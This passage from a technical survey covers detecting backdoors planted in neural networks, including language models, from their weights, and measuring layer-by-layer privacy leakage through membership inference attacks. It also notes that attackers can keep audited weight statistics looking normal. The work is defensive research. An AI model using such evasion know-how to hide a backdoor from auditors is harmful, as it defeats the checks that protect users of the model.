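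For convolutional layers, the matrix statistics also depend on how the auditor arranges the weights into a matrix. The weights of conv2 in the digit classifier could form a matrix with 32 rows, one per filter, or 16 rows, one per input channel. Both matrices have the same mean and kurtosis because they contain the same numbers, but their singular values generally differ. Two auditors can therefore compare spectral norms only if they arrange the weights in the same way.

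The Hessian spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. These eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions, and a planted backdoor may change that curvature. Unlike the other statistics, the spectrum requires some data to compute, because the loss depends on inputs and labels.

Huster and colleagues found that the Frobenius norms of clean and backdoored image classifiers from round 11 overlapped heavily, although larger norms seem likely in a backdoored model because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. Used as a detector, the norm was right half the time, which is no better than guessing. A random forest that received the norm of each weight tensor (one block of a layer's weights) separately reached 64% accuracy on new models. The norms therefore contain some information about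 the backdoor, but only in combination, and Huster and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strong justification for why these features work.

### Results by round

With the full list of features, the ICSI pipeline did much better than that in most rounds:

| Round | Task | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
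| 14 | Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

In five of the seven rounds, simple weight statistics separated clean from backdoored models almost perfectly. Most rounds took under an hour of computing. Object detection, which means finding and labelling the things in an image, took about 34 hours because the pipeline extracted many more features and calculated singular values for many tensors.

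The two weak rounds are more informative for an auditor. The method had an AUC of 0.99 on two sets of malware detectors but 0.72 on the third, so success on one set doesn't guarantee success on another with the same general purpose. An AUC of 0.72 means the ranking was still useful, but the cross-entropy of 0.97 means the stated probabilities were less accurate than giving every model a 50% chance of being backdoored, which would score 0.69. Reese and colleagues attribute such results to occasional mistakes made with high confidence.

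### Classifying the raw weights

Huster and colleagues tested whether the weights themselves, rather than summary statistics, could separate clean models from backdoored ones. They list each model's weights in a fixed order and train a logistic regression on these lists. The regression multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds up the products and converts the total into the probability that the model is backdoored.

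Most models have far too many weights for this, so the method first selects a subset. It trains a small classifier on each tensor alone and keeps the 25 tensors that best separate clean from backdoored models in held-out data. Within those, it ranks each weight by how far its own AUC is from 0.5 and keeps the top 1,000. It also divides each tensor by its standard deviation, which cancels any rescaling of the whole tensor but not the rescaling of individual units. Where all the models started from the same public model, it subtracts that model's weights first. Leaving out the subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15.

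The same method worked across different tasks, with AUCs of 0.96 on object detection in round 10, 0.99 on image classification, 0.97 on question answering, and 1.00 and 0.89 on reinforcement learning. In round 13, the second object-detection round, its AUC was 0.52, against 0.93 for the best other method. Its cross-entropy in that round was 1.14, so it often assigned high probability to the wrong label.

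In round 13, unlike in the other rounds, the hidden models had different triggers and a different distribution from the reference models. Huster and colleagues conclude that their detector is sensitive to major changes of this kind. A shortage of reference models is a less likely explanation, since rounds 13 and 15 had 121 and 120 of them, each covering three architectures. The only method that exceeded 0.8 in round 13 reconstructed triggers instead of relying on the weights alone. An auditor checking a model from an unknown supplier probably faces conditions more like those in round 13 than those in the other rounds.

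Detection worsened less when the change in trigger was smaller. Huster and colleagues trained 400 classifiers on Fashion MNIST, using either a checkerboard or a faint watermark as the trigger for the backdoored ones. When they built the detector from one trigger and tested it on the other, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 if they sorted the weights first, and between 0.45 and 0.63 if they didn't.

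The order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary, and sorting the weights removes its effect. Suppose one unit has incoming weights 0.5 and −2, and another has 1 and 3. The file might list them as (0.5, −2, 1, 3) or as (1, 3, 0.5, −2), and the network computes the same function either way if the next layer's weights are in the matching order. Without sorting, a linear classifier would compare 0.5 in one model with 1 in another, although they belong to different units. Sorting turns both lists into (−2, 0.5, 1, 3).

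The cost is that sorting throws away each weight's position. This matters little when models start from different random weights, because the positions carry no shared meaning. If all the models started from the same public model, the units tend to keep their places, and the position may be useful. These are the AUCs for image classifiers trained from scratch for a separate 2022 competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, and for the fine-tuned models of TrojAI's round 11:

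| Starting point | Architecture | Dataset | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Convolutional | MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| From scratch | ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| From scratch | ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| From scratch | Vision transformer | Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned | MobileNet | Street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned | ResNet | Street scenes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
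| Fine-tuned | Vision transformer | Street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting clearly helps with models trained from scratch. Whether it hurts with fine-tuned models is less certain. On the round 11 leaderboard, the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99, but on question answering, sorting lowered the leaderboard score from 0.97 to 0.81. An auditor who doesn't know how a supplier trained a model can't be sure which version to use.

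### Why larger models are harder

For a fixed dataset and type of trigger, Reese and colleagues found that detection became less accurate as models grew. They attribute this to spare capacity. If a small network needs nearly all its weights for its main task, some of them must change a lot to fit in a backdoor. A large network with an easy task can spread the backdoor over many weights, so that each changes too little to stand out from ordinary variation. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in question answering, where backdoors were easier to detect in two smaller language models, Electra and DistilBERT, than in RoBERTa. They suggest that developers avoid giving models much more capacity than the task requires, since tampering would then be easier to detect.

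Reese and colleagues warn that other differences, such as the number of features, could produce the same trend. A larger model provides more features, so the detector needs more reference models to avoid relying on chance differences. Suppose an auditor has ten clean and ten backdoored models. A weight unrelated to the backdoor will separate the two groups perfectly with a probability of 2 in 184,756. About 108 weights would do so by chance in a model with 10 million weights, and about 1,080 in one with 100 million. A detector built on those weights would classify every reference model correctly but fail on new ones.

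Architecture is another confounder. Large and small models often differ in design as well as size, and Reese and colleagues think backdoors may show more clearly in ResNet-like networks than in VGG-like ones. The trend is plausible, but these comparisons don't establish how much of it is due to size.

The method works better with more reference models. In round 9, Huster and colleagues had only about 23 models for each of nine combinations of task and architecture, and many of their detectors did poorly. Adding the test models made the reference set four times as large, and every detector then reached an AUC of at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. They estimate that the method generally needs about 50 reference models. Training 50 copies of a modern language model, some with backdoors, would cost far more than most auditors could afford.

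### The target class in the final layer

The methods described so far use whatever pattern separates the clean reference models from the backdoored ones. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) instead look for a pattern they had reason to expect. They examine only the last layer, whose weight matrix has one row for each class.

Write $w_i$ for the row of class $i$ and $z$ for the previous layer's activation. Each training step changes the row by

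$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y_i - \hat y_i)\,z,$$

averaged over the images in the step. Here $\eta$ is the step size, $y_i$ is 1 if the image's label is $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_i$ is the probability the network gives to class $i$. The bracket is positive only for images labelled $i$. In most networks $z$ comes out of a ReLU, so none of its entries are negative. Images of a class therefore push its row up, and images of all other classes push it down.

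Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in the digit classifier that turns every digit into a 7. The poisoned training set contains 3s with a bright corner pixel and the label 7. If the network gives one of these images a probability of 0.1 of being a 7, the bracket is 0.9, and the row for 7 gains 0.9 times $\eta z$. Most of that $z$ still describes a 3, because the pixel covers hardly any of the image. Poisoned images of the other digits have the same effect, so the features of all ten classes increase the weights in the row for 7, while every other row gains only from the features of its own class. The average weight in the row for 7 should therefore end up unusually high.

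To decide whether the highest row is unusual enough, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. It divides the gap between the largest value and the next by the whole range:

$$Q = \frac{\text{largest} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest} - \text{smallest}}.$$

If nine of a digit classifier's row sums run from 1.0 to 1.4 and the tenth is 2.4, the gap is 1.0 and the range is 1.4, so $Q$ is 0.71. The threshold for calling a value an outlier with 90% confidence is 0.468 for eight classes and lower for ten, so the auditor would flag the model and name the tenth class as the attacker's target. If the largest sum were 1.45 instead, $Q$ would be only 0.11. Using averages instead of sums, or multiplying the whole layer by a constant, doesn't change $Q$.

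Fields and colleagues tested this on 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from TrojAI. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models, hence the paper's headline claim of 98% detection, and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Triggers that applied an Instagram-style filter to the whole image were harder to detect. The paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% at a 9% false positive rate, but the accompanying table gives 16.3% at that rate. Some drop is to be expected, because the theory assumes that most features of the underlying image survive the trigger, and a filter changes all of them.

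The test can miss a backdoor if the target row's average starts out unusually low. This happened with a model that estimates people's ages. The backdoor raised the target row's average, as predicted, and lowered the others, but the target row still didn't stand out. Only a comparison with a clean copy revealed the change. The test also assumes a single target class. If a trigger makes a model classify each digit as the next one, every row receives extra pushes, so there may be no outlier.

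### Two detectors from May 2026

Two recent tools with the same lead author, Yinbo Yu, extend the idea. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which builds on the observation that a high average weight is only one way to favour the target class. The score for class $i$ is $w_i \cdot z + b_i$, so training can also raise the offset $b_i$ or adjust only the few weights that respond to the trigger. In one ResNet with a trigger blended into the whole image, the target's average weight looked normal, but its offset was the highest of any class.

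DFBScanner measures 12 properties of each class's row and offset, including the mean, variance, length and similarity to the other rows. It uses each measurement directly and in four versions that compare it with the other classes. Two combined measures bring the total to 62. The tool averages a selection of these into one score per class, then computes the cosine similarity between the list of scores and the average list from clean models. If the similarity is too low, it flags the model and names the class with the highest score as the target.

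The abstract reports that DFBScanner caught 97.17% of backdoored models and flagged 0.95% of clean ones. These figures come from the smaller of two benchmarks, with 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. On the full benchmark of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was similar, at 97.22%, but DFBScanner flagged 4.19% of the clean models. It was also weaker on some architectures, catching 80% of backdoors in a VGG network and 66% in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. This may be because both networks have several fully connected layers over which the anomaly can spread.

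HTell, presented by Yu, Yin and colleagues in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), tests the outputs of a network's head rather than its weights. It feeds random vectors straight into the head, the final block that turns features into class scores. If a backdoor has enlarged the region of feature space that the network assigns to the target class, more of the random vectors should fall in that region. With ten classes, a perfectly balanced head would give each class an average probability of 0.1. If one class averaged 0.6, HTell would probably flag the model and identify that class as the target.

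The random vectors have to resemble real activations, so HTell draws their values from between 0 and 1 for networks whose features are never negative, and usually from a bell curve centered on 0 for the rest. It caught 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and falsely flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. When the attacker poisoned only 1% of the training data, it caught 43 of 48 backdoored ResNets.

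Both tools need reference models to set their thresholds. DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, and HTell used 85 clean and 485 backdoored. The reference and test models came from the same four image datasets and mostly from the same software library, so these tests don't include the kind of mismatch that made linear classification fail in round 13. Yu and colleagues also tried DFBScanner without a separate reference set, by hiding a few backdoored models among clean ones and looking for outliers. With three backdoored models in each group, it found 51 of 54 and flagged no clean models. But this method uses the clean majority as the reference set, so it doesn't help someone who has only one file to check.

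Older detectors lost accuracy on these benchmarks, and DFBScanner and HTell could suffer a similar drop when other groups test them on their own collections. The average-weight test from 2021, retested for the DFBScanner paper, caught 64.08% of backdoored models and flagged 11.43% of clean ones, even with tuned thresholds. It was nearly perfect on the GoogleNet architecture but failed on PreactResNet18. BARBIE, published in 2025, caught 88% of backdoored models but also flagged 59% of clean ones, possibly because the benchmark's clean models started from many different random weights.

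### Where the signal appears

None of these detectors shows which layer an engineer should repair. The ICSI pipeline gives a single probability for the whole model. The linear method ranks tensors by how well they separate clean from backdoored models across the reference collection, so the ranking doesn't show where a backdoor is in the model under audit. Huster and colleagues also didn't alter the top-ranked tensors to see whether the backdoors stopped working.

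The research institute SRI International designed its TrojAI detectors to ignore the order of a model's layers so that they would work on unfamiliar architectures. One of them, which used histograms of weights and singular values, reached an AUC of 0.98 in a reinforcement-learning round, though others scored between 0.67 and 0.88. A detector can therefore work very well without information about depth.

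DFBScanner, HTell and the Q test examine only the end of the network, so any anomaly they report would be there, wherever the attacker had made the important changes. Fields and colleagues provide some direct evidence of this using TrojanNN, an attack that chooses neurons partway through a trained network, designs a trigger to excite them and retrains only the later layers. The chosen neurons were in the fourth convolutional layer of one speech-recognition model and the first fully connected layer of another. In both models, the target's row in the final layer was an outlier. The increase was almost twice as large in the second model, but an auditor with only one of the models couldn't infer the depth of the attack from the size of the outlier.

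These final-layer methods can often identify the target class, which narrows the search for a trigger but doesn't locate the backdoor.

### Natural and architectural backdoors

Some models that nobody has attacked behave as if they had a backdoor. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the network may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans" and note that attackers could exploit them like planted triggers.

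The labels in a test collection record only whether someone tampered with a model, and a model counts as clean if nobody did. If a detector flags a clean model that has an exploitable shortcut, the result counts as a false alarm, even though the weakness is real. A classifier trained on planted backdoors may also miss shortcuts that formed during ordinary training. An auditor therefore needs to decide whether to look for sabotage or for any exploitable weakness, because the labels only cover sabotage.

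A backdoor can also be in the architecture (the operations that connect the layers) instead of the weights. Someone could insert a step into the digit classifier that adds 100 to the score for 7 whenever the corner pixel is bright. The weights, and therefore every statistic computed from them, would be the same as a clean model's. To find such a backdoor, the auditor has to check the model's code and structure.

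Reese and colleagues point out that legitimate changes to a model, such as pruning, which deletes weights, and quantisation, which stores them with less precision, can also imitate or obscure the traces a backdoor leaves in these statistics. Attackers who know which statistics an auditor uses can often train a model to keep them looking normal, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

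### Checking the flagged models

When backdoors are rare, even an accurate detector's alarms are mostly false. The benchmarks don't show this because most of their models are backdoored. In DFBScanner's full benchmark, the share is 92%, so nearly every alarm is real. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 downloaded models have backdoors, and that a detector finds 90% of them with a 10% false positive rate. It would flag 9 backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models would have backdoors.

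The same calculation gives a fairer comparison of the published detectors, assuming that their error rates hold up outside the tests:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical (90%, 10%) | 9.0 | 99 | 8% |
| Average-weight test, as retested in 2026 | 6.4 | 113 | 5% |
| DFBScanner, small benchmark | 9.7 | 9 | 51% |
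| DFBScanner, full benchmark | 9.7 | 41 | 19% |
| HTell, full benchmark | 9.9 | 21 | 32% |

Only about half of the models DFBScanner flags would have backdoors at its lower false positive rate, 0.95%, and fewer than one in five would at its higher rate, 4.19%.

A flag from a weight classifier is also hard to follow up, because it's only a probability and includes no trigger to test. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then trying to reconstruct a trigger for each flagged model, a technique called trigger inversion. The simplest version takes clean images and a candidate target class, and uses gradients to find a small pattern that, when added to the images, makes the model assign most of them to that class. A class that needs a far smaller pattern than the others is a likely target. Other versions first look for neurons that switch the output to the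 target class, or search for the trigger's effect among the network's internal features.

Searching every class in turn is slow. K-Arm, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, works on one class at a time and keeps returning to those where the pattern is small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. The rate of shrinking matters because the true target's pattern isn't always among the smallest early on. In one TrojAI model, it was larger than those of many other classes until the fifth round of optimisation.

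Screening first saves a lot of this work. Neural Cleanse, a well-known inversion method, took about 383 seconds per CIFAR-10 model in tests by Yu and colleagues. At that rate, checking the 108 flagged models would take 11.5 hours, compared with 4.4 days for all 1,000. Its accuracy is a bigger problem than its speed. It found every backdoor in the MNIST models, where all the triggers were simple patches, and raised no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, where the triggers were more varied, it detected 52.78% of backdoored models and flagged 18.18% of clean ones. If its errors were independent of the first screen's, it would flag about 5 of the 9 backdoored models and 18 of the 99 clean ones. The share of flagged models that are backdoored would rise from 8% to 21%, but Neural Cleanse would miss nearly half of the backdoored models that the first screen caught.

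A failed trigger reconstruction doesn't show that a model is clean, but a successful one is much more useful than a probability that the model is backdoored, because the auditor can add the pattern to fresh images and count how many the model assigns to the target class. If a small patch works on nearly all of them, the model has an exploitable weakness, though this doesn't prove sabotage because the patch may come from a natural shortcut. The auditor could then replace one layer at a time to see which replacements stop the patch from working.

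## Privacy attacks run against one layer at a time

To measure privacy leakage, an auditor has to attack the network and see how much the attack reveals about the training data, because leakage, unlike a working backdoor trigger, causes no wrong labels to count. Several research groups have run such attacks on one layer at a time and used the success rate as that layer's privacy leakage score.

### From an attack to a layer score

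For membership inference, the auditor needs records from the training set (members) and records outside it (non-members). To test fc1 in the digit classifier, for example, the auditor runs 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members through the network and saves fc1's 512 activations for each image. The auditor trains a second network, the attack classifier, to distinguish members from non-members using the activations for half of the images, then tests it on the other half. If it classifies 620 of those 1,000 images correctly, fc1 scores 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The auditor repeats this for every layer.

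The attack classifier can also read gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's weights describes how those weights would have to change to fit a record better. Training pushes this gradient towards zero on the training records, so members tend to have smaller gradients. In the last layer, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial W_L} = (\hat y - y)\,a_{L-1}^{\top},$$

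where $\hat y$ contains the predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the true label and 0 elsewhere. Suppose $a_{L-1}$ has length 10 and any remaining probability goes to a single wrong digit. If the true digit gets a probability of 0.999, the gradient has length 0.014. If it gets 0.7, the length is 4.2.

Backpropagation computes the gradients of earlier layers from the same error, $\hat y - y$, so doubling the error doubles every layer's gradient. An early layer can therefore have a high gradient score partly because the output leaks.

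A fair test also needs members and non-members from the same distribution. If office workers wrote the member digits and schoolchildren wrote the others, the attack classifier could succeed just by recognising the handwriting. An auditor can check for this by running the attack on a network trained on neither group. A score well above 50% would mean that the groups differ in some way other than membership.

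*On Active Privacy Auditing in Supervised Fine-tuning for White-Box Language Models* (Sun, Wu and Zhang, 2024) uses equal numbers of members and non-members, with the non-members drawn from the same distribution as the training data. It also reports the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. None of the layer-by-layer comparisons described here reports that rate, so they can't show whether any layer lets an attacker identify members while wrongly flagging few non-members.

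### The first layer-by-layer results

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, attacked an AlexNet image classifier that someone else had trained on CIFAR-100. It has five convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Their attacker already knew 25,000 of the 50,000 training images, plus 5,000 non-members, and used them to train the attack classifier. These are its accuracies, in per cent, on 10,000 other images:

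| Layer attacked | Layer outputs | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| Second to last | 74.1 | 74.6 |
| Third to last | 72.9 | 73.5 |
| Fourth to last | not reported | 72.6 |
| All of the above | 74.6 | 75.15 |

Attack accuracy rises steadily towards the output. Nasr and colleagues explain that early layers extract simple features that work equally well on new images, while the last layers have more capacity to store details of particular training images.

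The differences are small, though, and chance alone would shift each accuracy by about 0.4 points on a test set of this size. The table also leaves out the earliest layers. AlexNet had overfitted badly, classifying 99% of its training images correctly but only 44% of new ones. An attacker who guessed "member" whenever AlexNet classified an image correctly would therefore score about 77.5%, which is better than every attack in the table. Its predictions already revealed so much about membership that it was a poor network for testing what individual layers add.

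Gradients helped much more against some other networks. They raised the attack's accuracy from 67.7% to 74.3% against a DenseNet trained on the same images, and from 67.6% to 73.4% against a network trained on shopping records. Against a ResNet, they raised it only from 62.2% to 64.3%. DenseNet and ResNet had similar gaps between training and test accuracy, but DenseNet had 25.6 million weights and ResNet had 1.7 million. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the extra capacity let DenseNet memorise more. They published layer-by-layer results only for AlexNet, where gradients helped least.

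### Later layers in other networks

Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers*, measured something different. They trained a seven-layer image classifier on half of a dataset, the private half. They then took one layer at a time, froze the rest, and trained that layer further in two ways: on the private half alone, to make it overfit, and on both halves, to make it generalise. For each version, they subtracted the average loss on the private half from the average loss on the other half. If the overfitted version has a gap of $\varepsilon_s$ and the general version a gap of $\varepsilon_b$, the layer's exposure risk is

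$$R = \frac{\varepsilon_s - \varepsilon_b}{\varepsilon_s}.$$

For example, gaps of 0.8 and 0.3 give a risk of 0.625. On all three datasets, the first layer had the lowest risk and the last convolutional layer had the highest, at 0.63 on MNIST and Fashion MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Mo and colleagues write at one point that the general version had the larger gap, but this must be a mistake, since a larger gap there would make every risk negative.

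The measure shows how much a layer could memorise with further training, which may differ from what it has already memorised. Dividing by $\varepsilon_s$ also hides how large the overall risk is. The MNIST network had a higher peak risk than the CIFAR-10 network, even though it generalised best of the three. Mo and colleagues later ran the last layers inside a protected area of a small computer's processor, which added less than 2% to the running time. They left tests against actual membership attacks for future work.

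In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) ran membership attacks on every layer, using the method of Nasr and colleagues. They wanted to know which layers organisations should encrypt when training a model together. In a gray-box setting, the attacker can see only some of the layers.

On the shopping records, the attack was 55.12% accurate on the second-to-last layer's output and 90.10% accurate on the last layer's. On MNIST, the accuracies were 50.81% and 64.49%. Mazzone and colleagues describe the MNIST difference as a 17.8-fold increase in leakage, because accuracy above chance rose from 0.81 to 14.49 points. The ratio is so large mainly because the attack's accuracy on the second-to-last layer was close to chance.

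The jump from the second-to-last layer to the last was about half a point in AlexNet but 35 points here, so the pattern's direction is more consistent than its size. Mazzone and colleagues trained on reduced datasets to make their models leak. Their shopping-record network had the same hidden layers as one that Nasr and colleagues had attacked using its outputs, with an accuracy of only 67.6%. Training length also mattered, since the attack on MNIST clearly beat chance only from about the 90th epoch. An auditor can't assume that a layer score from one training run will apply to another, even with an identical architecture.

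### Using layer scores in private training

In *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use layer scores to decide how to train a network. They focus on services that give customers a model's intermediate activations, which might reveal who was in the training data.

The standard defence is differentially private training. Each step limits every record's gradient to a maximum length $C$, sums the gradients and adds random noise proportional to $C$. This limits how much any single record can affect the weights. A smaller value of the parameter $\varepsilon$ means a stronger privacy guarantee.

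Meng and colleagues keep the noise the same in every layer but change how much each layer contributes to the limited gradient. They first train a similar network on public data, attack each of its layers, and record the attack's error rate $\mathrm{ER}_\ell$. In the private training, layer $\ell$ then gets the weight

$$w_\ell \propto g_\ell\,(\mathrm{ER}_\ell)^r,$$

where $g_\ell$ reflects the usual size of the layer's gradients and $r$ controls how strongly the scores matter. They scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which keeps the whole gradient within the limit and leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged. A layer that is easy to attack has a low error rate, so it gets a smaller share of the gradient and the same noise obscures more of it. In the CIFAR-10 network, the estimated error rates were 40.4% for layer 1 and 26.9% for layer 8. With $r = 3$, this reduces layer 8's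 weight relative to layer 1's by a factor of 3.4.

These are the attack accuracies, in per cent, on the CIFAR-10 network at $\varepsilon = 8$:

| Convolutional layer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard private training | 57.0 | 63.2 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Reweighted, $r = 3$ | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.9 |
| Reweighted, $r = 5$ | 60.9 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.4 | 66.9 |

With $r = 3$, the most exposed layer became 1.9 points harder to attack, but layer 1 became 2 points easier. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the peak fell from 68.5% to 65.6% and layer 1 rose from 57.1% to 60.6%. The method therefore moves leakage from late layers to early ones. That helps if the attacker will choose the layer that leaks most, but it could make attacks easier if the service exposes only an early layer.

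The experiments show that changing a layer's treatment changes its leakage, which attacking a finished model can't show. But they don't show that the layer scores were needed. The estimated error rate fell with depth for every public dataset tried, including house numbers and faces, so a rule that gave later layers less weight might have worked as well.

Meng and colleagues scored each attack classifier on its own training data, so a classifier that memorised that data would make its layer look more vulnerable than it is. Oddly, the five attack accuracies given for the CIFAR-10 network without private training are also exactly 100% minus the five error rates estimated on ImageNet. If both sets come from the same measurement, their apparent agreement isn't an independent check of the estimates.

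### Does combining layers reveal more?

In two studies, attacking several layers together worked hardly better than attacking the last one alone, which suggests that the layers leak much of the same information. Nasr and colleagues' attack was 75.10% accurate using only the last layer's gradient, and adding the outputs and gradients of all the layers they used raised this to 75.18%. Mazzone and colleagues likewise found little benefit over attacking only the last of the layers in the group.

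In *Stolen Memories*, Leino and Fredrikson (2019) reached the opposite conclusion. Their attack looks for features that the network relies on more than it should. In one example, a face classifier had learned to recognise Tony Blair partly by the pink background in one of his training photographs. This reliance is evidence that the photograph was in the training set, even though the label is correct.

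To measure such reliance, the attacker trains a proxy model on other data from the same distribution. For a network with a single layer, the estimated probability that a record $x$ with label $y$ is a member is

$$m(x) = \sigma\big((\hat w_y - \tilde w_y)\cdot x + \hat b_y - \tilde b_y\big).$$

Here $\hat w_y$ and $\hat b_y$ are the audited model's weights and offset for class $y$, $\tilde w_y$ and $\tilde b_y$ are the proxy's, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. If the audited model gives a pink background a weight of 1.5 and the proxy gives it 0.2, the difference is 1.3. If everything else is equal, a photograph with that background has a 79% chance of being a member.

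Deeper networks need an extra step, because unit 5 in one network may not detect the same thing as unit 5 in another. So Leino and Fredrikson keep the audited network's layers up to a chosen point and train only a new upper part as the proxy. They replace the weights in the formula with each feature's average influence on the output. An early layer's score therefore compares everything above that layer as well as the layer itself. A small network combines the scores from all the layers.

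In tests on four image datasets, the combined attack beat every single-layer attack. Leino and Fredrikson conclude that every layer plays some part in the leakage. But the combined attack was not always better than an attack that saw only the network's outputs (accuracies in per cent):

| Dataset | Outputs only | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.6 | 57.5 |
| Faces | 59.7 | 61.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
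| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

A second version, which learned how to compare the two sets of weights instead of subtracting them, reached 87.2% on CIFAR-100 but only 52.1% on MNIST.

The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. On CIFAR-100, the combined attack did no better than the outputs alone, so the single-layer attacks must all have done worse, and combining them made up for their weakness. Nasr and colleagues had much stronger single-layer attacks because their attacker knew half the training set, so combining layers could add little. They also combined only the last few layers of an overfitted network. Leino and Fredrikson's attacker knew no training records and combined all the layers of a smaller network. Their gain over the outputs alone was largest on MNIST, where the network had hardly overfitted.

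A gain from combining layers doesn't prove that each layer holds separate information, because averaging can also cancel errors. Three attacks that are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, are right 64.8% of the time by majority vote. The combining network may also correct badly set thresholds. If a layer's attack gives members a score of 0.7 and non-members 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 labels everyone a member, and the attack looks useless. A network that learned a threshold of 0.65 would separate the two groups perfectly. This might explain why, on MNIST, the combined attack gained more over chance than all the single-layer attacks added together. To rule out both explanations, researchers could retune each layer's threshold and compare the combined attack with several separately trained attacks on one layer.

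Leino and Fredrikson make a good case for judging attacks by precision, the share of records labelled as members that really are members. When they raised the threshold, the second version of their attack reached at least 75% precision on all four image datasets, though it found fewer members. An attacker could therefore be fairly confident about some records even on MNIST, where a simple attack on the predictions is almost useless.

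Sun and colleagues extend the combined approach to language models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. Their auditor is the company fine-tuning the model, which can inspect it after every epoch. One part of the attack condenses the outputs of the model's intermediate blocks, and another condenses the gradients and the loss. A classifier uses both to decide whether a text was in the fine-tuning data. This suits an auditor who wants to find as much leakage as possible in the whole model, but because the classifier combines these signals, its success rate can't be used to rank the layers by leakage.

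### Other secrets and other layers

Membership is only one fact an attacker might want. A property inference attack looks for some general fact about the training data that has nothing to do with the model's task. Mazzone and colleagues trained a face classifier to recognise gender, then tried to infer from each layer's gradients whether a batch of 32 photographs showed people labelled as Black. They trained the same network four times and got these accuracies, in per cent:

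| Layer attacked | First run | Second run | Third run | Fourth run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 66.9 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 86.7 |
| Second convolutional | 81.4 | 74.3 | 69.6 | 93.4 |
| Third convolutional | 88.1 | 72.0 | 79.1 | 91.8 |
| First fully connected | 95.1 | 53.2 | 66.3 | 99.9 |
| Second fully connected | 81.7 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 96.0 |

The first fully connected layer leaked the most in two runs, but in another an attack on it did barely better than chance. An auditor with only one of these networks could not tell how much the layer ranking depended on randomness in training.

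The attack failed on a second network, which recognised handwritten letters. Mazzone and colleagues tried to infer from its gradients whether the letters in a batch were upper or lower case. Accuracy was near 50% for every layer, and no layer or combination of layers did significantly better than chance, so the results gave no basis for ranking the layers.

Mazzone and colleagues note that several well-known attacks reconstruct training images by adjusting a made-up image, following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker needs the first layer's weights to calculate that gradient, so hiding the first layer stops these attacks. The researchers reached this conclusion by reasoning, without an experiment, and they acknowledge that another attack might get around this defence. Encrypting only the last layer would protect mainly against membership inference.

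### Can the loss alone be enough?

A more basic objection is that a membership attack may not need access to the network's internals. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) argues that the best possible attack uses the model only to calculate the record's loss.

They assume that training on records $z_1, \dots, z_n$ produces a set of weights $\theta$ with probability proportional to

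$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta, z_i)\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $T$ controls how much randomness there is in training. Let $p$ be the distribution of weights produced by training on all the other records but not $z$. Adding $z$ multiplies the probability of each $\theta$ by $e^{-\ell(\theta, z)/T}$, followed by a rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The evidence for membership is therefore

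$$\frac{P(\theta \mid z \text{ in})}{P(\theta \mid z \text{ out})} = \frac{e^{-\ell(\theta, z)/T}}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim p}\big[e^{-\ell(\theta', z)/T}\big]}.$$

The denominator depends on the record but not on the audited model. Everything the model's weights contribute comes through $\ell(\theta, z)$.

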